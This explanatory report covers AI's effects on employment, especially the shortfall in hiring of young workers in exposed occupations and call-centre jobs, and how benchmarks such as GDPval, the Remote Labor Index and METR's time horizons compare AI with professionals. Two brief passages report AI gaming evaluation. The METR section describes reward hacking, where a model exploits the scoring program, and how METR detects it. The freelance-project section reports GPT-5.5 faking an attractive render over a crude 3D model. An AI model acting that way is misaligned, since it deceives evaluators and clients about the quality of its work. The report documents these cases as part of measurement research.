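Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed group had grown as fast, it would have reached 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%, which is a shortfall of 19% (89/110 = 0.81). Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed jobs were dismissed. The shortfall has widened from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

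Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and that rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Most of those affected are therefore people who were never hired, so layoff counts don't include them.

The way people use AI in an occupation seems to matter more than how much they use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put three measures from Anthropic's usage data into one regression: automation, complementary use (in which Claude assists a person) and overall usage. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The association shrinks with age and is close to zero for workers over 40. Complementary use was associated with flat or rising employment, including a positive association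 of about 2 points for workers aged 41 to 49. This pattern is among the better reasons to suspect that AI contributed to the slower growth, because a general slump in office work would not obviously affect occupations differently depending on whether AI automates or assists. The automation result holds with newer usage data, but the results for complementary use are more mixed.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Trends in base salary hardly differ by exposure or age, although the records exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid exposed occupations. Salaries can also take years to adjust, so stable pay in 2026 is only weak evidence that pay will remain stable.

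### Whether AI caused the hiring gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as "early, descriptive indicators", not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, account for remote work, or replace β with any of five other exposure scores, but it holds up less well when they account for education.

Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates among its workers. In the sample that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without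 AI, which would make 9 points the better estimate. But if AI replaces the kind of textbook knowledge that a degree certifies, controlling for degrees removes part of AI's own effect, and the true figure is closer to 18. A similar gap appears among occupations that employ few graduates, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause of higher unemployment in exposed occupations. Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance records through October 2025 and found that the risk of unemployment in these occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then levelled off. The change tracks US interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. When their model lets interest rates affect exposed occupations differently from others, accounting for the period after ChatGPT explains almost nothing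 more. They also found, in LinkedIn profiles, that people who graduated in 2021 and 2022 were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates before ChatGPT came out.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI's effects began in November 2022, but weaker evidence against the hiring gap itself. Someone who has never had a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so a fall in the hiring of new graduates would barely show in those records. The records also sort workers into only 22 broad groups. In the payroll data, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and had lost that gain by November 2022. If the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

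Interest rates are harder to rule out as a cause of the early part of the decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate hardly changes. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software firms and banks. Interest rates explain the later part of the decline poorly, because the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Frank and colleagues point to another difficulty for the AI explanation. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that job advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates, whereas in the payroll data the loss is concentrated among the young.

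The size of the gap is also uncertain outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. In the ADP sample, young workers' employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was 2 points and could have been zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, and disagree most in education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found similar jobs at small firms that ADP's sample doesn't cover. The 19% is therefore good evidence that white-collar hiring really changed, but a poor estimate of how many jobs young Americans have lost.

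### Unemployment, earnings and actual use

Anthropic tested its observed exposure score against the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate. It compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who had no exposure. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT came out. Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a doubling of unemployment among the most exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but might have missed a rise of half a point.

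The same survey gives some support to the payroll evidence on hiring. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, with no such fall for older workers. The result is only just statistically significant, and some of these young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to university. It is still useful because it uses a different data source and exposure score from the payroll evidence.

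Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) compared five exposure scores in *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. They used several because a null result from one score might mean only that the score is bad. Their main score was the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that employment has not fallen widely in exposed jobs, which matches their own result for workers of all ages combined.

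Dominski and Lee's score, which tracks AI's improving abilities, gave a much gloomier result. According to Lund and colleagues, the study found that an extra 10 points of exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25. That seems too large, because two occupations 30 points apart would then differ by 17 to 26 percentage points in employment growth within two years. In the payroll data, the most exposed fifth of occupations grew only slightly more slowly than the average over more than three years. Some of the difference may arise because Dominski and Lee used the Current Population Survey, which has small samples for individual occupations.

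All of these studies infer AI's effects from what AI could do in an occupation, or from what one company's customers do with it. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard studied the actual use of chatbots in Danish firms and found small effects. They used the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues only to choose which occupations to follow. Frank and colleagues describe a second wave of Danish data, in which nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, still with no measurable effect on earnings. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they had already done so before ChatGPT, so a simple comparison would have wrongly attributed the difference to AI. A US survey linked to administrative records found small positive effects on wages and no decline in employment or job openings in exposed occupations.

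The Danish evidence rules out low uptake of the tools as an explanation for the missing effects. It is less informative about young people looking for their first job, because people who haven't been hired have no earnings that a chatbot could affect. Frank and colleagues found a sign of weaker pay for new graduates in the United States. Before December 2022, graduates whose first job was in a more exposed occupation earned more, after adjusting for field of study, university and other factors. That premium has since shrunk by about 70%. But the salaries are a data company's estimates, based partly on job title and employer, and ADP's records of actual starting pay show no clear relationship with exposure among young workers.

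### Call centres

Several of the newer scores put customer service near the top. Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure in Anthropic's ranking, after computer programmers, and a Microsoft applicability score of 0.44. Frey and Osborne had been less sure, giving them a 0.55 probability of automation. Sellers (2026) recalls in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said customer support would be "totally gone", a much stronger claim than any of the scores made.

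Call centre employment is shrinking slowly worldwide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight, and the latest fall is the steepest. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment grew in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT came out. Since then it has stalled or declined while other white-collar work has kept growing. This makes a general slump a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out other causes specific to call centres.

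By contrast, the industry has grown in the Philippines, one of its main centres. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports industry figures showing that contact centres and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million. The industry has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers across all outsourcing to 2.14 million at best. The cut could be an early sign of trouble, but it may simply correct an optimistic plan, since the old target required growth of almost 10% a year.

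The two sets of figures can both be right. The Philippine total includes office work other than answering calls, and it ends in 2025, while Revelio's data run into 2026. More importantly, one country can gain while the world total falls. A company that receives 1,000 complaints a day won't receive many more just because answering them has become cheaper, so the worldwide elasticity of demand for support calls is probably low. It can still be high for any one country, because clients can move their calls there from somewhere more expensive. AI may even make such moves easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour becomes easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier, and the article mentions an earlier AI translation feature on eBay that raised exports by 17.5%.

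The Philippine figures also don't show what would have happened without AI. The Straits Times notes that firms may have cut some positions while expanding others, and that hiring might otherwise have been stronger. The comparison will be even harder from 2026 on, because US politicians are trying to bring call centres home. A bill called the Keep Call Centers in America Act could make clients hesitate to expand in Manila, regardless of what AI can do.

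Job counts don't show what happens to the workers who leave. Revelio Labs found that among those in middle-income countries who move to another job, only 10.8% go into technical support, customer success, software or data work, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These jobs often have high exposure scores too.

### Which forecasts held, and how early

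Exposure scores have been more useful for identifying which occupations to watch than for predicting what would happen to them. Eloundou and colleagues published their ratings in early 2023. In Anthropic's survey data, young people's hiring into exposed and unexposed occupations visibly diverged in 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the shortfall in exposed occupations in August 2025. Anyone who used the ratings to choose which occupations to watch would have had a year or more of warning.

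The ratings did not predict which workers within those occupations would be affected. Raters considered a worker of average expertise, so a 23-year-old programmer and a 50-year-old one have the same score. The ratings also did not distinguish automating from assisting, and researchers could see that difference only once they had usage data. High scores have been wrong so far as forecasts of mass unemployment, though their makers did not intend them that way. But agents that can do a day's work are recent, and most of the employment data come from years when workers had only chatbots.

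A well-known study of offshoring gives reason for caution about exposure scores. About twenty years ago, it estimated that firms could move roughly a quarter of US jobs abroad. Anthropic notes that most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later. The study measured which jobs firms could move, but most firms had not moved them.

Exposure scores can also be compared with official forecasts. For every extra 10 points of observed exposure, the BLS projects an occupation's growth between 2024 and 2034 to be 0.6 percentage points lower. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues show no such relationship on their own. Agreement with the BLS is only modest evidence for a score, because past BLS projections have usually got the direction right but have added little to simply extending each occupation's previous trend. To be worth using as a forecast, an exposure score would need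 to predict better than that trend. Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's risk groups only with one another, so their results don't show how much of even the 51% fall in telemarketers could have been predicted from the earlier trend.

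## Comparing finished work with that of experts

Exposure raters judge a task from a short description, usually without seeing an AI attempt it. A more direct method is to give the same task to an AI and a professional, then ask someone qualified to judge the results. The outcome depends as much on the professional and the conditions they worked under as on the AI.

### How researchers make a human baseline

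A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the AI. To measure it, researchers recruit people, set their pay, time limit and tools, and score their work by the same rule as the AI's. Each of these choices can change the baseline. Suppose the test is to reconcile a ledger with a bank statement. Accountants paid a flat fee per ledger have a reason to hurry, while a bonus for accuracy would give them a reason to check their work. If they get twenty minutes and a calculator, and the AI gets an hour and can write and run its own programs, the AI may win because it had more time and better tools, even if it is no better at accounting.

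Small samples make a baseline imprecise. Suppose five accountants take the test and score 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average accountant then runs from about 51% to 89%, so an AI that scores 80% could be well above the average or somewhat below it. The result also depends on whether "expert" means the average member of the group or the best one. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five such accountants would typically score about 87%, so the same AI would beat the group's average but not its best member.

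Benchmark papers often leave out the conditions under which people took the test. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images, and only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those 49, only one stated a time limit for the people taking the test, and only one stated their screen resolution. Readers of most of these papers therefore can't tell whether people who missed a small detail in a photograph had enough time or a good enough screen to see it.

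Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human test and the AI's, and justify any unusual comparison, such as the best person's score against the AI's average. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why and give another point of reference. These details let readers give less weight to a poor baseline, such as one in which the "experts" in a virology test answered questions outside their own speciality.

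### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval at OpenAI from work that professionals had done in their jobs. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, weighted by their ratings, are done on a computer. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

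The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one applicant in ten contributed to the full set of tasks. An ordinary member of the occupation might be easier to beat than these experts.

Each task consists of a request, often with files to work from, and the professional's own finished deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The redesign tasks for industrial engineers, for instance, include measured drawings and require attention to visibility and walking distances. There are 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. The published results come from a "gold" set of 220, five per occupation. Half of these 220 tasks take a professional five hours or more. Professionals know what they meant by the requests they wrote, which could give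 the human side an advantage. To limit this, a reviewer from the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could complete the task with the information provided.

Another professional in the occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every AI model attempted each gold task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

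The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's work, though some reports also count ties as wins. If an AI wins 35 comparisons out of 100, ties 15 and loses 50, its win rate is 35% if ties don't count and 50% if they do. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons.

Those models are now far behind the best. Some newer results come from GDPval-AA, a variant that ranks models using Elo, the rating system used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons. These ratings show which model does better work, but not how often either would beat a professional.

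### What graders agree on, and what they notice

Patwardhan and colleagues found that two GDPval graders who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, with a tie against a win counting as half an agreement. Coin tosses would produce about 50%. If every comparison had a right answer and each grader independently got it wrong 18% of the time, they would agree roughly 71% of the time. Under those assumptions, an AI whose work is truly better on 20% of tasks would have a win rate of about 31%, and one whose work is truly better on 90% would have a win rate of about 76%. Using more graders per task would not remove this distortion if each comparison still counted separately. Some of the disagreement probably reflects legitimate differences in taste.

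Appearance influences the graders' choices. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 did better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude beat the other models on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, but GPT-5 came first when the deliverable was plain text. This suggests that presentation helped Claude's results considerably, but other differences could also explain the contrast. The plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, and the researchers ran Claude through its consumer app to use its new file-creation feature.

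A second experiment kept the tasks the same but gave GPT-5 new instructions to check its work for mistakes, convert its files to images and inspect those images for layout problems. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of its slide files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Better calculations may account for part of that rise, but the largest visible change was in formatting.

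Format can be a legitimate reason to reject work, as when a client receives a PDF full of black squares. But a handsome document may also make a grader less likely to find a wrong number, because layout is easier to see than an error in a formula. Preferences and checklists can also rank models differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Claude Fable 5.2 met more of the scoring criteria than Claude Opus 5.5 (66.1% against 61.2%) but had a slightly lower Elo rating (1785 against 1800).

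### From a win rate to time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues used the win rate to estimate how long a task takes when a professional tries AI first and redoes any draft that isn't good enough:

expected time = AI time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a gold task and 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If the professional reviews GPT-5's draft and redoes the task in the 61% of cases where the draft doesn't win, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, and the average cost falls from $361 to about $307. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as a professional and 474 times as cheap, but those figures leave out checking and redoing the work.

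In this calculation, AI saves time only if its win rate is higher than the combined AI and review time divided by human time. For GPT-5 that threshold is 28%. GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%, so using it would have slowed the professional down. The result is also sensitive to human time, which the professionals estimated themselves. The cost calculation uses an average of 6.7 hours, but the paper's table of task characteristics gives 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks. At 9.5 hours, GPT-5 would make the professional 1.24 times as fast.

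The professional could also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough, which would raise the speedup to 1.39. That estimate assumes every attempt has the same chance of success. A model that misreads a contract once may misread it every time, though the professional could reword the request after seeing what went wrong.

The formula also ignores reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewer misses one bad draft in five, the professional redoes fewer tasks, so the expected time falls to about 311 minutes and AI looks more useful. But 12% of the finished work is then bad drafts that the reviewer accepted. If fixing each one later takes an average of 13 hours, the entire saving disappears. A firm that measures only how fast its staff finish could mistake careless reviewing for a productivity gain.

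The harm done by a draft that falls short depends on what is wrong with it. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review GPT-5's work that had lost to a human's. Their most common verdict was that the work was usable but the human's was stronger. Only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23% of ratings, the professional thought the AI's version was better.

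A user who is happy with usable work would therefore redo only the bad and catastrophic drafts, which cuts the expected time to about 185 minutes, less than half the time without AI. But rare catastrophic mistakes can outweigh such savings. If a reviewer misses one bad draft in five, a catastrophic one would get through about once in 270 tasks. If it cost the firm $100,000, the average loss would be about $370 per task, more than the roughly $220 saved by using AI. The paper acknowledges that its estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

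### Whole freelance projects

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval, but the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* shows that it completed only 1.7% of the index's freelance projects. The best system at the index's launch in October 2025, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5%.

The human baseline in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is mostly past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, rather than answers to a researcher's test. Each of the 240 projects has a client's brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633. One brief asks for a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model with realistic images in two colours of gold. Another asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care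 company, set to a recorded voiceover.

Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which version is the professional's, which could count against the AI.

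Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. However, evaluators will usually agree when nearly every project fails. Two who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliably evaluators judge borderline work, which matters more now that AI completes a larger share of the projects.

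The standard of client acceptance probably explains little of the gap between the two tests. GDPval's headline result and the index's automation rate both count work that is as good as the professional's, and the index can also count slightly weaker work that still satisfies the brief. Project length is not a convincing explanation either. GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer, but Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) found that newer models did at least as well on the index's long projects, measured by the time they took people, as on its short ones.

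The kind of work seems to matter most. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The index includes architecture, 3D design, animation and audio, which often require specialised software and several files that are consistent with one another. Scale Labs found that about 46% of the early failures were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had technical problems such as corrupt files, and 15% had inconsistent parts, such as a house whose design changed between views. Some failures fell into more than one category. The early successes included report writing and data retrieval, where the skills GDPval tests would help, as well as sound effects and logos.

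Scores have risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is about one project, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be chance.

Part of the rise comes from giving the AI more resources. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. This is a fair way to find out what AI can do, but the difference between the 2025 and 2026 scores reflects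 these changes as well as differences between the models.

The budget also matters to a client. Suppose an agent spends the full $150 on a project that a freelancer would do for $200, and the client hires the freelancer if the agent fails. At a success rate of 41.3%, the average cost is $150 + 0.587 × $200, or about $267, before the cost of review. On a $2,000 project, the average would be about $1,324, a saving of about a third. An AI may therefore be able to do many cheap projects but not be worth trying on them at that price.

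The index has its own measure of savings, called autoflation, which is more generous. It is the percentage saved by using the cheapest option that succeeds on each project, human or AI, instead of using people for everything. Suppose people charge $200 for one project and $1,000 for another, and an AI can do only the first, for $20. Autoflation is 15%, because the total falls from $1,200 to $1,020. But a client doesn't know in advance which project the AI will fail, and trying it on both adds another $20 and the cost of two reviews.

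Reviewing is expensive, and AI can't yet take it over reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it so that its overall pass rate for older models matched that of human evaluators. But the judge passed 17.9% of the work of GPT-5.5, a newer model, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for estimating how much work a client would accept. GDPval's automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, agrees less well with human graders when it judges work by OpenAI's stronger models.

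### When nobody has written the brief

A fair criticism of GDPval is that professionals do much of their work before anyone could write a GDPval request. A finance manager may have to discover that a report is late, find out who has the figures and settle what the board wants to know. The AI gets all of this in the prompt and has one chance to answer. GDPval also excludes work that needs communication between people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Its gold set covers 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%, though it covers most of the broader skills and work activities.

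Patwardhan and colleagues accept the objection and say they are working on more interactive tasks. Graders rated 89% of the gold requests as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as requests in real work. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

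On balance, that experiment supports the critics. It shows that missing context matters, and GPT-5 still couldn't ask questions, as an employee normally would. It also doesn't show how much worse a professional would have done with the same short request. The 89% is more reassuring for someone who wants help with a task they already understand, because a professional who delegates to AI has to explain the task anyway. But explaining takes time, and GPT-5's average saving of 44 minutes per task would disappear if writing a full request took 45 minutes longer than starting the work.

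The Remote Labor Index only partly meets the objection. It tests whole projects, but the client has already written the brief and supplied the files. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and leaves out projects that require dealing with the client, such as tutoring and customer service.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, ran a test that more closely resembled a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged them by the standards it expects of people. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the scoring criteria. A research plan that meets two-thirds of the criteria may still have a flaw that makes it useless,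 so the models could not necessarily take over 65% of the tasks.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results in November for six models, including the two in its title. Those two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. The tasks come from one research organisation, so they are a narrow sample, and its standard may be higher than that of many employers. Still, Fable 5.2 fell short of that standard in the same month that Anthropic reported it completing two-fifths of the freelance projects. A freelance client needs one acceptable piece of work, while an employer also relies on staff to work out what needs doing.

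## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it completes

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both report percentages, which are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. Percentages also stop being useful once AI passes nearly every task. METR instead reports a time horizon, usually the length of task that an AI has a predicted 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

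When METR announced the paper, it said it used task length because AI agents often seemed to have the skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right, each step would take a person five minutes, and one mistake ruins the task. The agent would complete 89% of one-hour tasks but only 38% of eight-hour ones. Real success rates fall more gradually, perhaps because agents notice and correct some of their mistakes.

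### How METR times people and tests AI

METR chose tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person from a second to more than 20 hours. HCAST, a collection of software tasks, supplied 157 of them, and RE-Bench, the older benchmark of research engineering, supplied five. METR wrote the other 66, which are very short, for this purpose. The easier tasks include looking up a fact, and the harder ones include training a classifier. Each task has complete instructions, and a program can score the result.

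METR pays people to do the same tasks as the AI and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the contractors who complete it. Suppose one contractor finishes in two hours, another finishes in eight, and a third gives up after ten. The third attempt doesn't count, so the task's length is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours. If nobody attempts a task or nobody succeeds, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

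METR then runs the AI on each task, usually six to eight times, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. The scoring program marks each run as a pass or a fail. An AI can pass by exploiting the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and human reviewers decide which to re-score.

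### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR fits a separate curve to each AI's results. If t is a task's length and p is the AI's chance of success, the curve is

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of t lowers it by β, so a larger β means the odds fall faster as tasks get longer. For a given β, a more capable AI has a higher α.

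At the 50% horizon the odds are even, and log(1) is zero. So log₂(t) = α/β, which gives

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, and log(4) is about 1.386. Solving for t gives

t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.386)/β) = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β)

Take an AI with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.5. Its 80% horizon is 8 × 2^(−2.77), or about 1.2 hours. With t in hours, its α is 1.5, and the curve gives these chances of success:

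| Time a person needs | AI's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 27% |

An employer who needs 95% reliability could give this AI only tasks of up to about eight minutes. At 99%, the limit would be about 50 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

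Two AIs with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. If β were 1 instead of 0.5, the AI in the example would have an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a gap of about tenfold.

Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR sorts them into about 80 families. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, according to a research note it published in March 2026. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and runs at random, refits the curve, and records how much the horizon varies.

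### What a time horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do by how long they take people. A horizon of eight hours doesn't mean the AI works for eight hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, many of which an AI either always passes or always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). In 83% of cases, an AI either passed every run of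 a task or failed every run. METR's curve would predict about 60% if runs were independent.

Running the AI again after a failure helps less if it fails some tasks every time. If each attempt at every task has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed on 87.5% of tasks. If the AI instead always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third and has an independent 50% chance per attempt on the rest, its average success rate is still 50%, but three attempts would produce a success on only 62.5% of tasks.

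The horizon also doesn't apply to all work of that length. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves differ greatly in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Even within software, METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

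A long list of short tasks doesn't count as a long task. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From two seconds to a working week

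*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* puts the horizon of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, at two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 50 minutes by March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues first reported their results. The version published later that year, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

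As models improved, the suite had fewer tasks left that they couldn't do. In January 2026, METR enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then remeasured 14 models. The table gives five of those results and a later figure for Claude Opus 4.6, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
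|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

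The upper end of the interval is less than three times the lower end for o3 but more than twelve times for Opus 4.6, because the suite had few tasks hard enough to show where Opus 4.6 starts to fail.

The new suite left the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. But it shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The added tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Changing the tasks can therefore change the measured speed of progress.

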